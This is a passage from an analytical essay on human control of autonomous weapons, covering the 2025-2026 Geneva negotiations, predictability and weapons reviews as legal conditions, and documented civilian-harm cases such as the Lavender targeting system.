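This case fails nearly every serious test of meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes require accurate information, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being able to influence a system is not enough for someone who does not know when to do so. The stop button helps the people in the aircraft only if something on the screen gives the supervisor a reason to press it. His presence can even make things worse, because an investigator who sees that he had the button may blame him for not using it and pay less attention to the designer who gave him such a poor screen.

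### Is the phrase too vague?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames much of the deadlock in Geneva on the word "meaningful". Some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who programs the targeting software years earlier exercises part of the control. If both groups can support the phrase "meaningful human control", their agreement may settle very little.

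Defenders can reply that the law of war already relies on vague words. The rule against "excessive" civilian harm has no exact threshold, and few people would drop it for that reason. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the ambiguity as useful for starting negotiations, and Roff and Moyes always meant the details to come later.

Postponing the details leaves armies to decide them in practice. Bode argues that decades of using air-defence systems have led states to accept weaker human control as appropriate, without anyone openly choosing this. Loitering munitions, which circle while looking for a target, continue the trend. The anti-personnel models she examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away, so the location of the attack may be quite uncertain at launch.

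Manufacturers can also describe the same weapon in different ways. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. After a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone to attack without human supervision, STM said that an operator fully performs its missions.

Bode wants governments to specify what each person is there to achieve. The goals in the debate include correcting errors, acting in an emergency, protecting human dignity, keeping someone accountable and slowing decisions down. These goals can conflict. Hesitating helps a person whose job is to slow down an attack, but it could be disastrous for someone who has to stop an incoming missile. Two governments that both promise "human control" may have quite different jobs in mind, and asking what the person's job is would reveal this sooner than more debate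 about the word "meaningful".

### A ban in disguise?

Wood mainly objects that some versions of the standard would prohibit autonomous weapons while appearing only to regulate them. If a person has to control each attack as it happens, no weapon may select and engage targets alone. That requirement would rule out many missile defences as well as attack drones. Wood adds that it could even affect simple weapons that scatter several warheads, because the person who fires them cannot foresee the conditions under each one.

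The phrase "in disguise" is a little unfair, since Human Rights Watch and Article 36 openly campaign for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. Some supporters of the standard also read it less strictly. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow supervised missile defences, and Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several strikes.

The objection is stronger against a requirement to keep every weapon in contact with a person. Hepworth and colleagues point out that an enemy can jam the link, and that constant human direction would remove the speed that armies buy these machines for. Some of the lost benefits would be real, such as defending a crowded ship against ten missiles at once. But critics want to prohibit drones from hunting through a town for an hour without a radio link, so the loss of that ability is hardly an argument against their standard.

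Wood's alternative also depends on demanding assumptions. He assumes that armies act in good faith and that weapons do not learn in the field, and he requires users to know their weapons' weaknesses. Under those conditions, limits set before launch can do much to keep weapons under human control, but a regulator has to plan for armies that meet only some of the conditions.

### The wrong moment, or the wrong person

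Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the operator who can approve or stop an attack may have less control than anyone else involved. Public debate tends to focus on the operator, but developers choose the training data and design the screen, and commanders decide whether to use the weapon, against which kinds of target, where and for how long. By the time an operator sees a target, other people have decided most of what the weapon can do and what the operator can find out. The article therefore describes control as *embedded human judgment*, spread over design, command and operation.

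This is a better description of how armies work, and it suggests better remedies. A clearer screen might have prevented more deaths than telling the Patriot crews to be careful. But when many people share control, there is a risk that none of them has enough of it. In the bulldozer case, the engineer and the officer each made a reasonable judgement, but an essential fact never passed between them. Tracing requires one person who understands the whole situation. Armies that rely on embedded judgment therefore need to make sure that warnings from the factory reach the front, and to record who received them.

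Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with *meaningful human command*. In 2023, the ethicist Kate Devitt introduced the term and proposed "advanced control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they can no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on *mission command*, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them decide how. They think control suits machines that need constant direction, but that more capable machines should act within their commander's intent.

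They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and going around it would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. When the message gets through, the commander approves.

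This behaviour is sensible for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. A drone might have orders to ask before attacking anything near a school. If it found a tank there and could not reach the commander, it could attack because the overall intent was to destroy tanks. Later approval would not undo the attack. The proposal could still work for weapons if some limits stayed fixed when the radio failed, and Hepworth and colleagues call for firm guardrails. But most of the protection would then come from those limits, which look a lot like control.

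Mission command also relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust. A lieutenant who misreads an order can explain his reasoning and face a court. When the subordinate is a machine, the commander bears all the responsibility, and it is much harder to check how the machine has interpreted the order.

Holland Michel's suggestion is *mindful human control*. He wants the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to be aware of their own biases, tiredness and missing information. He thinks that "meaningful" control can be too passive, because someone might have "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". Software could help by making users check another source for civilians before they can approve an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had paid attention or had blindly trusted the machine. (Toby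 Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has similarly proposed "meaningful human deliberation".)

A mindfulness requirement would catch the operator who approves a target every 20 seconds without thinking. It would help less with the supervisor with the bad screen, who could concentrate fully and still not know that the "missile" was an aircraft. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but investigators could establish how long an operator took much more easily than how attentively they thought. His requirement for deliberate, unhurried decisions also fits poorly with missile defence. Mindfulness seems most useful as an addition to the other requirements, especially for people who approve attacks one by one.

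### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States avoids "meaningful human control". Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute article, American negotiators refused the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". (The Geneva drafts had by then moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines both vocabularies.)

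The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard would hold back armies whose enemies ignore it. The appropriate level of judgement also depends on the weapon and its task. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input when it fires than a loitering munition in a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini would agree with that example, so their disagreement with the United States is not about whether control should vary.

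Meaningful human control depends partly on what a person must be able to do. An officer who studies the intelligence, chooses an area and launches a drone that nobody can recall has used judgement, perhaps very good judgement, but can no longer affect what happens. The Lieber Institute article says that under American policy, people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon "when necessary". This wording does not specify when that is, and a weapon can meet the policy's definition of an autonomous weapon without having an override.

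"Good faith" would shift attention further, from what people can do to what they honestly believe. The supervisor who sees only the label "missile" may let the system fire in good faith. He would fail most tests of meaningful control but might pass this one, unless "care" also required somebody to give him a better screen.

The wording also affects who decides how much human control is enough. Under the American approach, each government sets the appropriate level for its own weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the 2012 policy was quite strict as written, but it let senior officials approve exceptions, and a government can rewrite its own policy at any time. A weapon that fails an American review one year could therefore pass the next without any change to its design.

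## Predictability as a legal condition for using a weapon

Governments that reject the phrase "meaningful human control" may still accept a narrower condition that nobody may use an autonomous weapon in circumstances where they cannot anticipate its effects. Supporters of this condition argue that the law of war already contains it, whether or not a treaty ever states it explicitly.

### The argument from existing law

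The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker must judge whom and what an attack will harm, and keep that harm within the limits of international humanitarian law (IHL).
2. An attacker can do this only by anticipating the weapon's effects in the circumstances of the attack.
3. So an attacker may not use a weapon in circumstances where its effects cannot be anticipated.

Hardly any government disputes premise 1 in general terms. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that IHL applies fully to weapons with AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts of the 2026 debates, which are not official records, so they are more reliable for a government's position than for its exact words.) Governments disagree, however,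 about where their duties come from. Turkey, which has not joined the First Additional Protocol, said that the Geneva text could bind each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

Premise 2 is more controversial. Some delegations in Geneva objected that "predictable" is not an agreed term in IHL. According to the UN transcript, a delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, conceded that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement. But the delegate argued that the duties to take precautions and to assess proportionality presuppose that an attacker can foresee the effects of an attack. This seems right, at least for proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage.

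Premise 2 concerns the effects of an attack, so it requires outcome predictability, not advance knowledge of every action the machine will take. The crew of a Phalanx gun on the open sea can satisfy it without knowing when the gun will fire. The premise also cannot require certainty, since no gun crew knows where each fragment of a shell will land. Much of the argument in Geneva was about how predictable the effects must be.

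A commander who has done everything feasible to predict a weapon's effects may still fail to comply with the law if the prediction is poor. Attackers must take *feasible* precautions, but the First Additional Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol", and makes no exception for commanders who did their best. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects well can also usually choose a different weapon or wait.

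A government can accept this argument and still see no need for a new rule. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide how people control its weapons. Austria replied at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Both states agree that IHL applies, but under Russia's approach each army would also decide whether its predictions were good enough.

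### Two ways to write the condition

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The December 2025 text from the Geneva expert group, the GGE on LAWS, prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects in the circumstances of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

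The ICRC's version covers design as well as use. A weapon that rewrites its own target profile after launch could violate it by design alone, whereas the Geneva prohibition applies only when someone wants to use the weapon. The December text partly filled this gap with a separate paragraph, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

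The ICRC also requires that people be able to explain a weapon's effects. Suppose a classifier has correctly identified tanks in thousands of varied trials, but no engineer can say which features it relies on. Its users might be able to anticipate its effects well enough for the Geneva text, but they could hardly explain them. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for such a legal requirement, which would rule out some ways of building a weapon altogether and could exclude a machine that works well. But explanation gives some protection where testing has gaps, because an engineer who knows that a classifier relies on mud to identify tanks can foresee mistakes that no trial has revealed.

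"Limited" adds a requirement that the ICRC's sentence lacks. A commander who accurately predicts that a weapon sent into a town will attack about 200 civilians has anticipated its effects but has not limited them as IHL requires. The word "limited" comes from the First Additional Protocol, while "anticipated" makes explicit what is implied, according to the argument above.

Because the Geneva text refers to IHL, cautious governments can read it as restating rules they already accept. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) similarly describes the prohibition, along with the requirements for predictable and explainable weapons, as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC wants other rules to go further than existing law.

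### "Predictable", "explainable" and "traceable"

The December text does not use the word "predictable". A July 2026 draft added a requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and states argued about it during the Group's last week.

Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama defended the new terms on September 2. Mexico said they provided a basis for meaningful human control and accountability, and Spain called them cornerstones for compliance with IHL. Human Rights Watch had asked states to preserve them the day before, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Ukraine, which faces attacks by drones with AI and flies its own, supported keeping "predictable" and "reliable". Its delegate called this "ordinary common sense", because anyone responsible for using such a weapon must care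 about both.

France proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" to the text, and Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom supported such a qualifier. Singapore pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text set. Australia said a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects lawful.

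The rule needs a qualifier, even though one may look like an attempt to weaken it, because no machine is perfectly predictable. Without a qualifier, the rule would either prohibit every autonomous weapon or leave each government to supply its own. The ICRC itself wrote "sufficiently" in 2021 and "adequately predictable and reliable" in August 2026. The more serious problem is that "adequately" alone does not specify a purpose. Australia's explanation specifies one, and would have made a better rule than the single word.

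The United Kingdom objected separately to "traceable". Some delegates seemed to associate the term with holding a person accountable, but the British delegate said that engineers generally use it to mean that people can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain considered this closely related to explainability and suggested keeping only "explainable".

However, a system can be traceable without being explainable. A log might show that a drone labelled a bulldozer "tank" at 2:14 a.m. with a score of 91%, although nobody can explain why. Investigators would still learn that the software made the error and that no operator had picked the bulldozer. They could not learn this from a general explanation of how the classifier works, so removing "traceable" could mean losing useful evidence.

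The Utrecht delegate suggested dropping the disputed terms and putting their substance into other paragraphs of the draft. The draft already prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, and it also dealt with testing, biased data and whether users understand a weapon's limits. Traceability had the least coverage in those paragraphs, so the delegate suggested adding that states should keep operational logs to review how a weapon had functioned. Armies would know how to comply with that requirement, but they could easily disagree about what "traceable" means.

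On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft. He acknowledged that some delegations saw the terms as neither agreed in IHL nor commonly understood, but said he had added clarifications instead of deleting the paragraph because it was very important to many others. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three requirements. Britain had wanted to keep explainability and drop traceability, so the compromise was almost the opposite of what it had sought.

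The chair also made a smaller change that could matter more. The December text required states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects "are understood". The new draft required only that they *can* be understood, because, as he explained in the United Nations transcript, understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could meet the new standard by issuing a clear manual, even if nobody read it. The standard would therefore give little protection to the officer who wrongly believed that a tank-hunting drone would spare bulldozers.

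### What states adopted in September

The Group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. In EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari quotes the final definition from paragraph 25, which covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

When the chair presented the report the following week, he said that its measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The weaker verb, "understood", had therefore remained. He also listed prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and accountability measures, but did not mention predictability by name.

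On September 3 the chair removed the paragraph about making and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some governments would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, New Zealand and several others regretted the removal. Without the paragraph, the text is closer to a condition on using a weapon and further from the ICRC's proposal, which would also restrict design.

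Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report does not fully reflect the progress states had made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The report, which is not a treaty, recommended that the Convention's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how to continue the work.

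### The November decision

The Review Conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the 128 member states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. The states will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegate had called the remaining work on the text largely technical, and wanted the drafters to state legal principles accurately and label anything that was not law. Russia raised procedural objections in November and repeated that IHL already governs these weapons. Since the Convention works by consensus, any member can block a treaty mandate.

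Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. In September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 governments that accepted the Group's elements as a basis for negotiations, compared with the 42 that had signed a joint statement a year earlier. By the time of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

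The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. Both reactions are understandable. The Group may now draft an instrument, while its earlier mandate covered only "elements". However, Turkey had already said in September that the Group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

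For at least two more years, the condition will probably bind states only as far as existing law implies it. A military lawyer who wants to stop an attack in 2027 will have to rely on the older treaties and the legal argument, so the quality of that argument matters more.

### Predictable and still unlawful

The predictability condition rules out some unlawful attacks, but an attack whose effects are perfectly predictable can still break the law. For example, a guided missile may hit a school exactly as its crew intended. The December text separately prohibits attacks on civilians and requires distinction, proportionality and precautions.

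A harder case arises when the machine behaves as predicted but the target's use has changed. The ICRC describes a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon with that bus in its target profile may identify it correctly and kill a busload of commuters. A better classifier would not correct this error, because the error lies in the commander's knowledge of how people are using the bus.

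The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These rarely become civilian objects between launch and strike, whereas a bus or a bridge is a military objective only because of its use, purpose or location, and can lose that status within minutes. The rule would have excluded the fuel pumps and propane tanks that Russia reportedly chose as targets for its test drones, since neither is military by nature, but it would do less to protect people near a military tank.

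The December text would have restricted the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. That restriction was gone by July, and the ICRC asked for a stricter version to be added.

The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ban would apply however predictable a particular weapon is, so a manufacturer could not escape it with better test results. This makes it easier to enforce than a condition about a weapon's effects. It would also prohibit uses that might be lawful,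 such as against soldiers in a remote desert position with no civilians for miles, although those soldiers might still try to surrender.

### How predictable is enough?

In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) doubts that "predictable" can work as a requirement. (Kate Conroy is the ethicist who introduced the term "meaningful human command" under the name Kate Devitt.) She told a Red Cross conference that what counts as predictable enough is likely to be subjective and to vary with an organisation's military objectives. For example, an army that badly wants to destroy a target may be more willing to judge the effects predictable enough.

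Nobody has set a numerical threshold for predictability, and a single number would probably be a mistake, because how precisely an attacker must predict the harm depends on the decision. The law provides no figures for acceptable civilian deaths, but suppose a commander judges that one or two would not be excessive for destroying a missile launcher and that ten clearly would be. If the forecast is zero to one deaths, the attack is proportionate at either end of the range, and a more precise forecast would not change the decision. But the commander cannot tell whether the attack is lawful if the forecast is anywhere from zero to thirty.

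This suggests, as a rough test, that a commander can predict the effects well enough if the legal answer would be the same for every outcome he cannot reasonably rule out. Australia's remark about informing human judgement lends some support to this test.

The test is still partly subjective, because somebody has to decide what one can "reasonably" rule out. Proportionality also concerns the harm an attacker expects, so a remote chance of thirty deaths does not automatically make an attack unlawful, and two honest commanders could disagree about how remote the chance must be. But they would have to disagree about something specific, such as whether a market might open during the mission, and an investigator could check the facts afterwards. A bare claim that the weapon was "adequately predictable" would be much harder to investigate.

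The test is also clear in extreme cases. A commander who sends a drone to search a town for an hour, with no idea who will be on its streets, fails it under almost any view of what is reasonable. People will disagree about less extreme cases, but that is true of most legal standards for attacks, and this test is no worse than the proportionality rule's ban on "excessive" civilian harm.

### When the harm goes to plan

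Conroy's other, more troubling objection is that a focus on predictability is "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes", since some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current wars arguably comes from attacks that people planned meticulously and that AI carried out exactly as asked. In the cases she had in mind, people "in the loop" got the results they wanted, so a rule against unpredictable weapons would not have prevented the harm.

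She is right that the condition does not cover these cases. One reply is that other rules do, and that predictable weapons make those rules easier to apply. If a weapon reliably does what its users expect, a commander whose attack kills forty civilians cannot easily blame the software. A good forecast is also evidence that the commander knew what the attack would do, which can help to prove a war crime.

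This reply holds only if somebody prosecutes, and for many attacks nobody does. It also doesn't address the worry that diplomats, engineers and lawyers may spend their limited time making machines predictable and neglect the decisions about which targets to put in them. A certificate of predictability could even make an attack look more respectable than it is.

Still, the objection shows that predictability is not enough, which is no reason for states to stop requiring it. Planned and unplanned harm both kill civilians, and states can have rules against both. Conroy herself wants people to understand how an autonomous weapon works before they deploy it, and she considers stronger weapons reviews the easiest improvement to achieve.

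### Weapons reviews

A weapons review is a legal check that a state carries out on a new weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The reviewers, usually lawyers working with engineers, first establish what the weapon is for and whether any treaty bans it outright. They then examine evidence of how it behaves and judge whether soldiers could use it lawfully in the settings it was designed for. They may approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. If the reviewers of the tank-hunting drone had learned that it could not tell tanks from bulldozers, they could have limited approval to areas without construction machinery and required a warning in the manual.

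A review can therefore meet part of the condition. It can establish how a weapon behaves in particular surroundings, but ministry reviewers cannot know who will be on a given street two years later. The commander has to find that out, and needs the review's findings to identify which facts about the street matter.

What a review can establish depends on the tests behind it, so delegates debated how the text should describe those tests. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted it to require "realistic" simulations. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since an army may be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways. The Utrecht delegate objected to removing the word "variable" before "environments", because an army could then test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions that do not match its actual use. Some image recognisers score well on familiar pictures and badly on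 new ones, which suggests that testing in variable environments matters.

Armies keep updating a weapon's software after its legal review, which creates another difficulty. Under the December text, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects. Britain suggested "material" as the more familiar standard in weapons reviews, and the chair adopted it. Neither word helps much with a learned network, since engineers rarely know exactly what an update has changed. On the safest reading, states would test the weapon again after each retraining and use the results to decide whether it needs a full legal review.

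Networks of machines are even harder to review. Sari explains that one sensor may detect a target, a separate program may process the data, and a weapon elsewhere may strike, in a combination that can change with the circumstances. Under the September definition, reviewers might have to examine sensors and programs that are not weapons. They would also have to assess combinations that nobody has assembled yet.

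Not every state carries out reviews. Ukraine's delegate observed that some members of the First Additional Protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. The United States is not a member, but its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be reviewed and tested. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Pentagon must also demonstrate a system's capabilities and limits in "realistic operational conditions". Australia has convened expert meetings to improve the practice of legal review. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third, held in Geneva in March 2025.

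The main weakness is that states review their own weapons, mostly in secret. The December text encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, while allowing for national security and trade secrets. Turkey insisted that the September report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Outsiders can see that a state has a review process, but rarely whether the state has ever rejected a weapon through it.

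### Limits on how a weapon is used

A commander can meet their part of the condition much more easily if the weapon can do less. Under the December text, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep these restrictions, along with an assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission.

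Suppose an officer wants to destroy a rocket launcher parked in a depot yard at the edge of a town. She has a drone that searches for military vehicles. If she released it over the town for an hour, she would have to anticipate what would happen on every street, and she can't. So she limits the search area to the yard, the targets to rocket launchers, the time to four minutes and the number of attacks to one.

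She knows from the limit on area that she has to watch the yard, but she also has to look beyond it, because people can enter during the mission. The longer the mission lasts, the farther out she has to look. In four minutes, someone could walk in from about 340 metres away or drive in from more than 3 kilometres, so she has to check the surrounding paths and the road to the gate.

The limit on target type keeps the drone away from delivery vans, provided the classifier can distinguish them from permitted targets. It also makes the target's legal status more stable. The ICRC prefers targets that are military objectives by nature because their status is less likely to change. A van that carried ammunition in the morning may now be carrying bread, but a rocket launcher will still be a military objective four minutes later.

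Limiting the drone to one attack matters because the first explosion changes the scene. Neighbours may run into the yard to help the wounded, and an ambulance may follow. The officer's forecast was about a yard with two guards in it, so it is of very little use in judging a second strike three minutes later. She should check the yard again before ordering another attack.

Under the December text, states "should" adopt these restrictions, while the rule against effects that nobody can anticipate is a prohibition. An army could therefore ignore every suggested limit without automatically breaking the rule. But if its drone searched a town for an hour and killed people there, the army would have to show how it had anticipated those effects, and it would have very little evidence if it had set no limits on time or area.

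## Risks to civilians in war

Apart from landmines, the public record of autonomous weapons killing civilians consists of one fairly well-documented attack, in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and several claims that outsiders cannot check. Many more civilians have probably died in attacks where software recommended the target and a person approved it.

When software recommends targets but does not control a weapon, its mistakes cause harm only if a person acts on them. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist. It campaigns separately for a treaty on weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

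With either kind of system, civilians can die because a person or machine mistakes them for a target, they enter the target area after launch, nobody has time to check the target, the same error recurs in many attacks, or nobody can call off the attack.

### Mistaken for a target

The crew of the *Vincennes* killed 290 people after mistaking an airliner for a fighter. People also make such errors when they have plenty of time. In Kabul in August 2021, American analysts followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours and concluded that its driver, who worked for an aid group, was preparing a bombing. They ordered a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

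Nobody has documented a comparable case in which an autonomous weapon mistook civilians for soldiers. The closest claim is about the V2U, a Russian drone. According to OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the V2U finds and attacks targets without a radio link and has attacked groups of people, including at markets. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which does not name any market or victim.

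If the claim is true, the drone may have labelled shoppers as soldiers. Or its developers may have given it the target profile "group of people", in which case it identified the shoppers correctly and whoever wrote the profile is at fault. Witnesses at the market could not tell which had happened. A better classifier would help only if the drone had mislabelled the shoppers.

The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Either the V2U's attacks killed no civilians, or she did not think the reports about them were good enough to count as documentation.

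### A scene that changes after launch

On April 12, 1999, an American aircraft fired a missile at a railway bridge near Grdelica in Serbia. A weapons officer steered the missile using a camera in its nose. A passenger train came onto the bridge, and he saw it only about a second before impact. At least ten people died. The missile had no autonomy in choosing its target, and the officer could see where it was going, but he had decided to attack before the train arrived, when the bridge was empty.

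Nobody has documented a similar accident with an autonomous weapon, although a long search leaves far more time for one.

Drones with terminal guidance, which engage targets but do not select them, leave a much shorter gap. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Once a pilot has pointed it at a target, it will dive in and hit even if the pilot loses contact with it, including under heavy jamming.

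The pilot knows what the camera showed at the moment of lock-on. If the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and locks on from 500 metres, it takes 18 seconds to arrive. Someone walking normally covers about 25 metres in that time, enough to leave a house and reach a truck parked outside, and the pilot cannot react if the link has failed.

The software may also save some bystanders. A drone without guidance can crash wherever it is when it loses its signal, while one with guidance at least flies to something a person has looked at. No public evidence shows how often either happens. A death in those 18 seconds would look like a death from any other drone strike, and the pilot's choice of a target near houses would probably have contributed more to it than the software.

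### Hurried approvals and repeated errors

Israel's use of the Lavender software is the best-known case of people approving a machine's output too quickly to check it. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination (Abraham, 2024).

According to the account summarised by Fortune (2024), the Lavender software learned from data on people the army considered militants. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with those people. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly reached 37,000 names. Lavender was not itself a weapon, since officers decided whom to bomb and pilots or other crews carried out the attacks.

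The officers knew about Lavender's 10% error rate. This rate must refer to the people on Lavender's list, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of Gaza's more than two million people, the list would have had over 200,000 names.

Officers normally spent 20 seconds on each name, only to confirm that the person was male, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024). That check would catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a militant, but it would let through every man on the list, whether he was a fighter, a teacher or someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

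The errors probably also followed a pattern. According to Fortune, the training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat the habits of rescue workers as signs of militancy. If so, it would repeat that error for rescue workers all over Gaza. An officer reviewing one name at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern, but a team that thoroughly investigated a few hundred randomly chosen names might well find it.

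The army could have checked each name more carefully. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred officers could finish in about five weeks. This would have slowed the army's attacks, but nothing in the software required speed.

The military's other choices would have killed civilians even if every name on its list had been right. The Conversation describes a second system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. People who bomb a man at home at night can predict fairly well who will be with him. The software made such a long list possible, but the human choices about where to strike and how many bystander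 deaths to accept seem to have caused most of the harm.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In its statement, the military denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

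These positions are partly compatible, because officers can formally make every decision and still approve nearly everything in 20 seconds. The dispute is about how carefully they checked, and the army has not published the records that would settle it. Fortune could not verify the sources' claims. Human Rights Watch separately documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Its findings make the sources' general account more credible but do not confirm the 20-second or 10% figures.

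#### Iran and Sudan

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

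Maven, like Lavender, recommends targets for people to attack. There is no public record of what those people knew about each target, or of how any particular recommendation led to a strike. An old map or a careless analyst could have caused the same errors, so the critics' explanation is plausible but unproven for now.

The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method creates its own shortage of time, and should not be able to use it as an excuse. This argument applies rather well to a planned bombing campaign, but not to a ship's crew under missile attack, where the enemy sets the pace.

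Observers have also expressed concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Sudan, but no documented case has emerged there of a weapon selecting its own target and killing civilians.

#### Repeated errors in weapons

A fault shared by many autonomous weapons could recur much faster than a fault in a target list, because nobody approves each attack. Nobody has documented this yet. Meduza reports that the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia flew in groups of about six, in successive waves, so a shared fault could have recurred many times. But public accounts describe only one drone's final approach in any detail.

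### Nobody to call it off

Jamming in Ukraine has made drones that need no radio link very attractive. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports a 2025 attack on Russian aircraft in which software took over when the drones lost their signal. Aircraft on a military airfield are an easy case because they are large, distinctive and usually far from civilians.

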